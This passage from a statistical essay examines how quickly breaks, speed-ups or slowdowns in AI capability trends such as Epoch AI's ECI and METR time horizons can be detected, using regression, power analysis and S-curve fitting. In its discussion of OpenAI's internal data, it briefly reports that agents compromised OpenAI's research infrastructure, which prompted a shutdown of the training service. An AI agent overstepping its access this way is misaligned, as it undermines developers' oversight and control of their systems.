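The same approach gives a probability for each date. If all dates are equally likely at the start, each date's probability is roughly proportional to RSS^(−n/2), where RSS comes from the two-line fit with a break on that date. Suppose the best date for the 16 flagships leaves an RSS of 3.2 and another date leaves 3.4. The second date is then (3.2/3.4)⁸, or 62%, as probable as the first, so the data favor the first only slightly. A date that leaves 4.0 is 17% as probable as the best date.

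Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in its date for the change in slope by resampling the data. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI associates with the speed-up, began with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, about three weeks after the interval for the date ends. The test can show that the slope changed, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

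The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the oldest scores. Four of the 17 records date from a 14-week period in 2021 and 2022, and their uncertainty ranges are 18 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI advises caution with ECI estimates from before 2023. Refitting the published scores without those four, with the break still in April 2024, gives about 3 points a year before the break and 16 after it. The break is clearer than with all 17 records, but the ratio rises from about two to about six because the earlier period now consists mainly of the long wait after GPT-4. The scores therefore support a claim that progress sped up much better than a claim that its speed "nearly doubled".

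METR's time horizons show a similar break, which Epoch AI dated to October 2024, with an acceleration of 40%. The 15 record time horizons in Epoch AI's data, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, give a doubling time of about 6.6 months before that date and 4.6 months after it. Excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3 raises the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one from 1.4 to about 1.8. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent AI models, half METR's original seven months. That figure comes from a separate line through recent models, which need not meet the line through earlier ones. Many of the same AI models set records in both series, so the two support each other less than independent measurements would.

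### Correlated residuals and unequal error bars

The tests so far assume that the residuals, the distances of the points from the line, are independent. But in a capability series, neighbouring points tend to fall on the same side of the line. For example, o3 and o3-pro are versions of one AI model, and both appear in the ECI record series. A benchmark that suits one generation of models also raises several scores together.

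If the correlation between neighbouring residuals is φ, and it fades steadily with distance, the true variance of a slope is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the usual estimate. With φ = 0.3, that factor is 1.86, and the F of 6.5 for the 16 flagships would fall to 3.5, which is not significant even for a date fixed in advance. Epoch AI's F of about 10 is above the threshold of about 8.6 for 17 AI models and an unknown date, but a correlation of 0.08 would bring it below.

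Seventeen points are too few to measure a correlation that small, because the standard error of φ is about 1/√17, or 0.24. An analyst can still generate correlated deviations in step 2 of the simulation and report how large φ must be before the result disappears. The residuals should come from the two-line fit. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a single line through the compute multiplier lay above the points in the middle and below them at both ends. A real bend produces this pattern, as does strong correlation, so an analyst who treated it all as correlated noise would miss the bend.

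When scores have error bars of different sizes, the fit should give more weight to the more precise scores. The weights should also account for real differences between AI models, so each score's weight should be 1/(m² + d²), where m is its measurement error and d is the typical real difference. For example, if two models have measurement errors of 0.3 and 0.9 doublings and d is 0.4 doublings, the first should get about four times the weight of the second. Weighting by measurement error alone, which is an easy mistake to make, would give it nine times the weight. A few precisely measured models would then determine the slope, and the test would count their individual strengths as part of the trend.

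### The supposed pause in global warming

Global temperature data once showed a false slowdown of this kind. After the very hot year of 1998, temperatures seemed to level off, and for over a decade scientists and commentators discussed a "pause" or "hiatus". In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the warming from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05°C per decade, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951. Temperatures then reached new record highs in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

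Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, found no statistical evidence that the trend had ever slowed, or that the three record years marked an acceleration. The data fitted a steady rise since the 1970s with random variation around it.

A rough calculation shows how the pause arose. Since the 1970s the trend had been about 0.17°C per decade, with a scatter of about 0.1°C from year to year. The slope of a line through 15 such years has a standard error of 0.06°C per decade, so the pause's slope of 0.05°C per decade was two standard errors below the trend. For a period chosen in advance, a shortfall that large has a probability of about 2%, or about 7% if neighbouring years are correlated with φ = 0.3. But nobody had chosen 1998 in advance. It stood out among many possible starting years because a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had pushed it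 about 0.2°C above the trend. One year that hot at the start of a 15-year series lowers the slope by 0.05°C per decade, over 40% of the shortfall.

The usual chart also had a new trend line from 1998 that started well above the end of the old one, which implied a sudden jump in temperature followed by slow warming. Rahmstorf and colleagues list such broken trends among the pitfalls. Most of the slowdown disappears if the two lines have to meet.

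The equivalent in AI would be starting a trend line at GPT-4, which scored above the earlier trend, and treating the next year as a new regime.

The same caution applies to speed-ups. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) searched four temperature records up to 2023 for changes of slope and found none after the 1970s in most of them. It calculated that the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for the tests to detect it. Foster and Rahmstorf later subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. This removed enough noise to make the faster warming after about 2015 statistically significant, which a few more years of data might also have done.

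### Jumps that look like bends

A change in level can pass for a change in slope. Suppose an evaluator switches to a weaker scaffold, and every later AI model scores one doubling lower than it would have. The pace is the same before and after, but two lines that have to meet can only follow the drop by bending, and the analyst reports a slowdown. The remedy is another term:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − t₀) + d·(1 if t ≥ t₀, otherwise 0)

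Now d measures the jump and c measures the change of slope. If releases are evenly spaced and the break is in the middle of the series, the extra term doesn't make c any less precise. It increases the standard error of c by about 30% if the break is three-quarters of the way through, and by about 70% if only the last tenth of the series comes after the break. Recent changes of slope, which people most want to know about, are the hardest to distinguish from jumps.

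In TasteVal, a jump at the break could have produced part of the large F. Claude Opus 4.5, the last AI model before the break, had a compute multiplier of 0.12. GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, had 0.28, and GPT-5.4, released later still, had 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn also fitted one continuous line with a kink. The typical doubling time after the break was then 2.5 months, against 2.7 with unconnected lines, so the faster pace does not depend on the jump. It depends a little more on the newest releases. Without the last two AI models, the break was significant in 82% of resamples, compared with at least 91% under every other variation.

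Anthropic's data are harder to interpret. In the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for acceleration in its internal version of the ECI. It included only its own record-setting models, placed a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and for each break divided the slope after it by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

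A single high score can produce a range that wide, because the same excess over the trend adds more to the slope when the break is placed closer to that score. Anthropic later fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. If the break is at Opus 4.6, about two months before Mythos Preview, those 5.8 points add 35 points a year to the slope, and the ratio is 3.6. If the break is at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, they add 15 points a year, and the ratio is 2.1.

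Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points and did not know whether the faster trend would last. Its checks included a walk-forward analysis, which refits the index at each past release using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new AI model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. If so, the latest break would be unremarkable. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its largest uncertainty.

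Later releases did not settle whether the slope had changed, partly because of the rule for choosing points. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell on the old trend, but they scored below Mythos Preview, so they set no record and left the ratio unchanged. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), which was above the old trend and level with Claude Mythos 5, which scored 161.3. In its system card, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier point and did not interpret its score as a further change of slope. A rule that counts only records excludes every later model that falls back to the old line, even though such models would suggest a one-time jump.

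METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 had more data points because it included unreleased AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that the internal index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. That range extends well below the confidence interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much as chance error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the range to differences in how METR analysed the benchmarks.

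Data from unreleased models help most in distinguishing a one-time jump from a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope, and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope started ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise. On these figures, a speed-up at Anthropic is likely, and a factor of 1.6 fits the data about as well as a factor of two.

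### Breaks that come from a change of leader

A record series that covers several developers can also bend when one developer overtakes another. Suppose one developer's AI models gain 8 points a year, and a rival's start 10 points lower but gain 14. The rival takes the lead after 20 months, and from then on the record series rises 14 points a year instead of 8. A test would detect a clear break, although neither developer's rate of progress changed. The highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so a change of leader can create a false speed-up or hide a real slowdown at the former leader.

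*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) makes a related argument about the breaks in the ECI. It attributes the frontier's speedup in 2024 to OpenAI's models, which led for long enough that OpenAI's trend and the frontier's were nearly the same. On this account, Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. If so, each company sped up once, and it would be a mistake to multiply the two ratios to get a fourfold acceleration.

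METR's figures are compatible with this. When it included AI models from all developers, the ratio since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Testing each developer separately would avoid the problem of changing leaders, but the series would be very short. Anthropic's line up to Opus 4.6 was based on eight models. Even with ten, F has to reach almost 11 before a break found by searching is significant.

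## How large a slowdown the data could reveal, and how soon

A test that finds no slowdown is informative only if it would probably have found a real one. For a trend line, that probability depends on how widely the data scatter around the line, the number of AI models and the length of time they cover.

### The standard error of a slope

A fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores, b = Σwᵢyᵢ, in which each AI model's weight is wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². If the scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ (the scatter), the variance of the slope is σ²Σwᵢ². Substituting the weights gives

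SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

If n AI models are released evenly over T years, the squared deviations of their release dates from the mean date sum to about nT²/12. The standard error of the fitted slope is then about 3.5σ/(T√n), where σ is the residual standard deviation around the trend line. Doubling the number of models in the same period cuts the standard error by 29%, while doubling the period with the same number of models halves it. At a steady release rate, waiting twice as long doubles both the period and the number of models, which makes the slope estimate 2.8 times as precise.

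The estimate improves further if the new line must start where the old one ends. The analyst then measures how far each AI model falls below the old line, extended past the break date t₀. The sum becomes Σ(tᵢ − t₀)², or about nT²/3, which halves the standard error.

### When growth halves in the imagined series

In the hypothetical series, growth falls from 3 doublings a year to 1.5 at a known date. AI models on the new trend are 0.75 doublings behind the old trend after six months and 1.5 behind after a year. The table shows the change in growth, 1.5 doublings a year, divided by its standard error. The old trend is assumed to be known exactly, except in the last two rows.

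| Data after the break | Lines must meet | Level may jump |
|---|---|---|
| 6 AI models over 6 months | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 over a year | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 over a year, scatter doubled | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 over a year | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 12 over a year, old trend from 36 over 3 years | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 12 over a year, old trend from 12 over 1 year | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The test has about a 56% chance of detecting a change of 2.1 standard errors, and a 19% chance of detecting one of 1.1. So after six months, it detects the halving slightly more than half the time at best. If the level may also have jumped, even a complete stop amounts to only 2.1 standard errors after six months, and the test would miss it almost half the time.

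To have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown, the change in slope must be 2.8 times its standard error. With one AI model released a month, reaching that point takes about 7 months if the trend lines before and after the slowdown must meet, and 11.5 months if they need not. Doubling the scatter lengthens these waits to 11.5 and 18 months, and halving the number of models lengthens them to 9 and 14. Requiring the lines to meet is only safe when the tests and the set-up were the same before and after the slowdown.

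The last row is closest to many real disputes, because the old pace is often measured no better than the new one. A slowdown is even harder to detect when the break date is unknown. With 24 AI models, searching for the date raises the threshold from about 2.1 standard errors to 2.8 and lowers the chance of detecting the halving in the last row from about a half to about a quarter.

### Epoch AI's simulated accelerations

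Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly an index like the ECI would reveal a sudden acceleration. In their worked example, they generated 600 AI models with random release dates over ten years, along with 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. Capability rose in a straight line until a break, then rose faster. Each AI model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% were kept. They then estimated capabilities from those scores alone and fitted two lines to the frontier, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

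When noise was moderate and all AI models sped up, this procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulated data are much richer than the imagined series, with 60 AI models a year and a scatter of one to two months of progress. If every AI model counted and the index measured capability perfectly, a doubling of the pace would equal four to six standard errors after three months. In the imagined series, it would equal 1.5. The formula that Ho and colleagues print also adds noise only before the break. That may be a mistake in the text, but if the simulation did the same, it would have made detection too easy.

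Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the fourfold increase predicted by the standard error formula, in which the waiting time grows with the noise to the power 2/3. The share of AI models that sped up mattered less. Detection was 27% faster when all of them sped up than when only a quarter did.

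The size of the acceleration made little difference, although by the formula an eightfold acceleration should show up in about a quarter of the time that a twofold one needs. This may be because the detection rule compares the ratio of slopes with a fixed threshold and ignores the uncertainty in the ratio. If the threshold and the true ratio are both two, the estimated ratio exceeds the threshold about half the time, no matter how much data there is.

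The rule also raised many false alarms. When the simulated trend had no break, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the prior probability of a real acceleration is 10%, an alarm at the 38% rate raises that probability to only 23%, even if the rule never misses a real acceleration. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability would rise to 69%. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the study describes the detection of a twofold speed-up within two to three months as reliable and doesn't mention the false alarms. The paper recommends using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

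On real data from 2023 onwards, the procedure found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of two. Adding the sparse earlier data lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The rule therefore misses the best-supported change of pace in the index, despite its high rate of false alarms.

### Why slowdowns take longer to detect

Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, and their detection times do not apply to slowdowns by the same factor. Doubling the pace of the imagined series adds three doublings a year to the slope, while halving it removes only 1.5. If releases are monthly, the break date is known and the trend lines before and after it must meet, the test reaches 80% power 4.5 months after the pace doubles and 7 months after it halves.

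Using only record-setting releases widens the difference between the time needed to detect a doubling of the pace and the time needed to detect a halving. Of every twelve monthly releases, about six set a record at the original pace, about nine after the pace doubles, and only about four after it halves, so a slowdown leaves fewer data points. If records scatter as much as ordinary releases, detection takes 5 months for the doubling and over 10 for the halving. Records actually scatter less, which shortens both times, but the halving still takes about twice as long to detect. A series of flagship releases avoids this loss of data because it includes AI models that don't set records.

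### What "no significant slowdown" leaves open

A year after a suspected break, an analyst measures a slope of 2.6 doublings a year, down from 3, with a standard error of 0.5. The difference is less than one standard error, so it is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 3.6 doublings a year, which means doubling times between 3.3 and 7.5 months. The data are compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to a near-halving of the pace, which readers can see if the report gives the interval.

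To claim that progress has not slowed much, the analyst needs a different test, called an equivalence test. The analyst chooses in advance the smallest slowdown that would matter. For a fall of one-third, from 3 doublings a year to 2, the analyst has to show that the slope is above 2. The lower limit for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, which here is 1.8 doublings a year. Because this is below 2, the data do not rule out a one-third slowdown.

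With a standard error of 0.25, the limit would be 2.2, and the analyst could rule it out. A slope of 2.5 with the same standard error would be significantly below 3 and also significantly above 2. The analyst should then conclude that progress had slowed, but by less than a third.

Showing that little has changed can take longer than finding a large change. If the imagined series keeps its pace of 3, the analyst needs about 9 months of monthly releases to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-third slowdown, or 14 months if the level may have jumped.

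### Watching a series as it grows

People usually judge a trend each time a new AI model comes out. A prediction interval shows which scores would be unsurprising for the next one. It has to allow for the scatter of that AI model and for the uncertainty in the line:

SE(next) = σ√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

After twelve monthly releases in the imagined series, the 95% interval for the thirteenth extends 1.3 doublings either way, a factor of about 2.5. If progress stopped completely after the twelfth release, it would take six to seven months for a typical new AI model to fall below the interval. One disappointing release is therefore very weak evidence of a slowdown.

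One impressive release is also weak evidence. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative and that over 100 hours was more likely. But METR's estimate was only 0.7 doublings above a trend that starts at Opus 4.5 and doubles every four months, and that gap is smaller than the estimate's measurement error. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which suggests that the original median was better than the revised forecast, although the comparison is loose because they used harder tasks.

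The time since the last record is also evidence, provided the analyst counts releases as well as months. Records in the imagined series are on average 0.3 doublings above the trend. If the trend continues after such a record, the chance that none of the next three monthly releases sets a new one is about 3%. Even if the last record was a full doubling above the trend, the chance of six releases in a row without a new one is only about 1%.

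A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines small shortfalls that mean little separately. Engineers use it to notice when a production process starts to drift. For each new AI model, the analyst calculates how far the score falls below the old trend, divides by the scatter, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary variation from building up, and the maximum keeps a run of good scores from offsetting a later decline. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, often 4. If the trend has not changed, a false alarm occurs on average once in about 340 releases. If growth in the imagined series halves and each monthly release lies exactly on the slower trend, the shortfalls are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, and the total passes 4 at the eighth release.

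The chart depends on an accurate estimate of the old trend. A slope estimated from twelve AI models released over a year has a standard error of 0.5 doublings a year. If the analyst overestimated the slope by that much, AI models exactly on the true trend would set off a false alarm at the sixteenth release.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every release makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but an analyst who tests the slope of an unchanged trend after each of twelve monthly releases will find a "significant" change at some point about 30% of the time. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.9 standard errors at every test keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%. In the imagined series, with lines that must meet, detecting the halving with 80% power then takes about nine months instead of seven. Ho and colleagues recommend that future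 work on their detector use sequential methods like this one.

### The plateau claims of late 2024

In late 2024 several reports suggested that making AI models larger was bringing smaller gains. *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, an article by the investment firm Foundation Capital, collected the main ones. OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had reportedly improved far less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and was not consistently better at coding. Google's latest Gemini had reportedly fallen short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed a model. The article concluded that progress, formerly exponential, now looked more like an S-curve.

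Neither time horizons nor the ECI existed yet. But Ho and colleagues later scored AI models that were already public, on a scale where the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year from 2023 to 2025:

| AI model | Release | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 |
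| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 1.97 |

By the end of 2024, the record had risen by 0.49 units in under seven months, almost a year's progress at the average rate, so these scores do not show a plateau at that point. The flat stretch came earlier, between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Most of the latest rise came from o1-mini, a reasoning model, while the reports were mainly about the gains from training larger models, so leaving o1-mini out tests their claim more fairly. A line through the remaining AI models from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises 0.47 units a year. Assuming a scatter of 0.1 units, the 95% confidence interval for that slope runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the data rule out a complete stop but are consistent with almost any smaller slowdown. Starting at GPT-4 instead lowers the slope to 0.21, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.37.

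That lower figure could support a claim that progress had slowed if the earlier rate were known. However, Ho and colleagues have only a handful of AI models from before 2023 and consider those models' scores much less reliable. Testing the claim about Orion requires a plot of capability against training computation, where diminishing returns from size would appear. A plot against release dates can keep rising despite those diminishing returns if developers find another source of improvement.

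The series published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025 had only 12 frontier models spread over six years. Ho and colleagues note that it pointed to a possible acceleration in 2024 rather than a slowdown, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

### The plateau claims of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and commentators again argued that progress was stalling. METR's time horizons were available by then. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, listed 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20.

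GPT-5's measured time horizon was 0.57 doublings longer than that of o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. METR's long-run doubling time was then 210 days, which implied a gain of 0.54 doublings, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. But if each time horizon has a standard error of 0.58 doublings and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the gain is 1.1 doublings. Based on this comparison alone, GPT-5's true time horizon could have been no longer than o3's, or more than three times as long.

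The trend over several AI models also showed no sign of a stall. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. If the 2025 figure came from about seven AI models over seven months, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings, its slope of 2.7 doublings a year had a standard error of 1.1. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.9 doublings a year, which corresponds to doubling times from two years down to ten weeks. The data in August 2025 therefore suggested a speed-up but were too few to rule out a large slowdown.

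Much of the disappointment was about missed forecasts. ryan_greenblatt had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. A commenter in the discussion that tdo started noted that AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, required a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario appeared to about 75%. This gain of 11 points in four months was about half what the scenario required, but scores were still rising.

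Frequent releases may also have made GPT-5 seem a smaller step than it was. Ho and colleagues later estimated that capability rose by about 1.0 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They suggest that people noticed the later gain less because it came in stages, through models such as GPT-4o and o3.

### Naam's argument from company data

The most detailed recent case for slower progress is Naam's comparison of extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Part of it compares the lengths of the time horizons. Extrapolating METR's measure to the best AI model of 1 September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam instead extrapolates for the AI models that the companies' data cover, the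 ratios fall to 33 and 41. About three-quarters of each original gap therefore comes from comparing different AI models.

Even a real 33-fold gap would not show a slowdown, because a constant gap does not change the slope of the trend. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields of work, although their absolute time horizons differed greatly.

Naam also argues that growth has been slow, and for that the relevant source is the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports its success rates for tasks that AI agents completed without human help. Two of them are enough for a rough reconstruction of the time horizon. If each group of tasks counts as one length in the middle of its range, on a logarithmic scale, METR's curve passes through both points and gives the values in the lower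 rows:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and they did grow slowly. The 50% time horizon, calculated from the same four success rates, doubled every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported for its own tasks, but far from a plateau.

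The two rows differ because the fitted curve became flatter. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so β fell from 0.69 to 0.46. The 80% time horizon is then much shorter than the tasks that determine the curve, so a small error in the data changes it a lot. If success on 4 to 8 hour tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% time horizon would hardly have changed. Data on shorter tasks would give a much more precise 80% figure than this reconstruction can.

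OpenAI's measurements also differ from METR's in ways that could distort a trend. In the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate of 46% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, equivalent to about 0.6 doublings of time horizon on the October curve.

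During the year, researchers delegated more of their higher-level and longer work, which could lower the success rate within a group and hide progress. They may also have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do, which would exaggerate progress. METR's suite avoids both effects because every AI model attempts the same tasks.

Naam's claim of slow growth covers the four months from June to October, which included an unusual interruption at OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A real but temporary slowdown is therefore plausible, and four months of data could not distinguish it from a lasting one.

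There is less evidence about pace on Google's side of the argument. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI models are automating some parts of the work. This finding concerns the speed of Google's research, so it does not conflict with a steady rise in time horizons. It also does not establish how large an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Either company could measure the pace in real work by giving its March and October AI models the same sample of past research tasks and publishing the difference in performance with its confidence interval.

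## Why early data cannot separate exponential growth from an S-curve

People who argue that AI progress will level off often fit a logistic curve to past scores and read off its ceiling. If growth is still in its early phase, the scores contain very little information about that ceiling, and chance largely determines the estimate.

### How the ceiling drops out of the early curve

The logistic curve is

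y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and y is half of L. Well before t₀, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters:

y(t) ≈ L exp(k(t − t₀)) = [L exp(−kt₀)] × exp(kt)

This is exponential growth at rate k. L and t₀ appear only inside the square bracket, which sets the starting level. Early data can determine the bracket's value but not L and t₀ separately, because a higher ceiling L with a later inflection point t₀ can give the same value.

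In the imagined series, which starts at one hour and doubles every four months, each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by four months. The inflection point comes at two years with a ceiling of 64 hours, and at three years and four months with a ceiling of 1,024 hours. After one year, the first curve has reached 7.1 hours and the second 7.9, a difference of 0.16 doublings, which is a third of the scatter of a single score.

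### The gap between the two curves

Let f be the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached, so that f = y/L. Rearranging the formula gives exp(k(t − t₀)) = f/(1 − f), so the early exponential, extended to the same date, stands at L × f/(1 − f). The logistic curve is at L × f. Dividing one by the other leaves 1 − f, and the logistic curve therefore lies

−log₂(1 − f)

doublings below the exponential. Its growth rate at that point is k(1 − f). With an initial doubling time of four months, this gives:

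| Share of ceiling | Time from inflection point | Gap in doublings | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 months before | 0.07 | 4.2 months |
| 10% | 13 months before | 0.15 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months before | 0.42 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 75% | 6 months after | 2.00 | 16 months |

At a quarter of the ceiling, the gap between the exponential and the S-curve is still smaller than the scatter of 0.5 doublings. The inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up, is also invisible on the usual chart, because the chart's scale is in doublings and on that scale the S-curve bends gently downwards from the start.

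At the inflection point, the S-curve is one doubling below the original exponential, but the analyst has to estimate that exponential from the same scores. Suppose AI models come out monthly, starting 23 months before the inflection point. An exponential fitted to all 24 scores partly follows the bend, so its slope is 2.5 doublings a year instead of 3, and the S-curve is only 0.26 doublings below it at the last release. The next table shows how much of the bend is left after refitting, and the power of a 5% test designed for the bend's exact shape. Any practical test would have less power.

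| Last release | Gap from original exponential | Typical misfit after refitting | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before inflection | 0.44 | 0.04 | 6% |
| At inflection | 1.00 | 0.11 | 19% |
| 6 months after | 1.94 | 0.22 | 69% |
| 12 months after | 3.17 | 0.36 | 99% |

If older data on the same scale had determined the original exponential exactly, the 24 scores up to the inflection point would be enough to detect the bend 98% of the time instead of 19%. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from uncertainty about the earlier trend.

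### A worked example of an unstable ceiling

Suppose seven AI models are released four months apart, and their time horizons lie exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 128 hours. The last model is at the inflection point. The other two columns show the closest logistic curve with a ceiling of 512 hours and the closest exponential.

| Month | Ceiling of 128 hours | Ceiling of 512 hours | No ceiling |
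|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 23.7 | 23.1 |
| 20 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| 24 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| 36 (forecast) | 114 | 261 | 437 |

Up to month 24, the curves stay within 0.23 doublings of each other, but by month 36 the highest forecast is almost four times the lowest.

Now keep the first six scores and change only the last one. The best-fitting ceiling moves as follows:

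| Last score | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 44 hours | 64 hours |
| 64 hours | 128 hours |
| 85 hours | 512 hours |
| 93 hours or more | None |

The values in the top and bottom rows are each about half a doubling from the true value, or roughly one standard deviation of the scatter. Ordinary variation in a single release is therefore enough to halve the estimated ceiling or remove it.

Small changes in the scores move the best-fitting ceiling a long way because the likelihood is almost the same for every ceiling from 128 hours to infinity. A curve's likelihood is the probability density it gives to the observed scores. With independent, normally distributed errors, it is proportional to exp(−RSS/2σ²), where RSS is the residual sum of squares and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For the original seven scores, the curve with a ceiling of 512 hours has 86% of the true curve's likelihood,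 and the exponential, which has no ceiling, has 77%. A small change in the scores alters these likelihoods only slightly, but that is enough to put the maximum at a very different ceiling.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, took slightly noisy data from an S-curve and measured how well every combination of ceiling and inflection date fitted it. With only early data, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. With more data, the range narrowed to a long band in which a higher ceiling went with a later inflection, and only later to a single combination.

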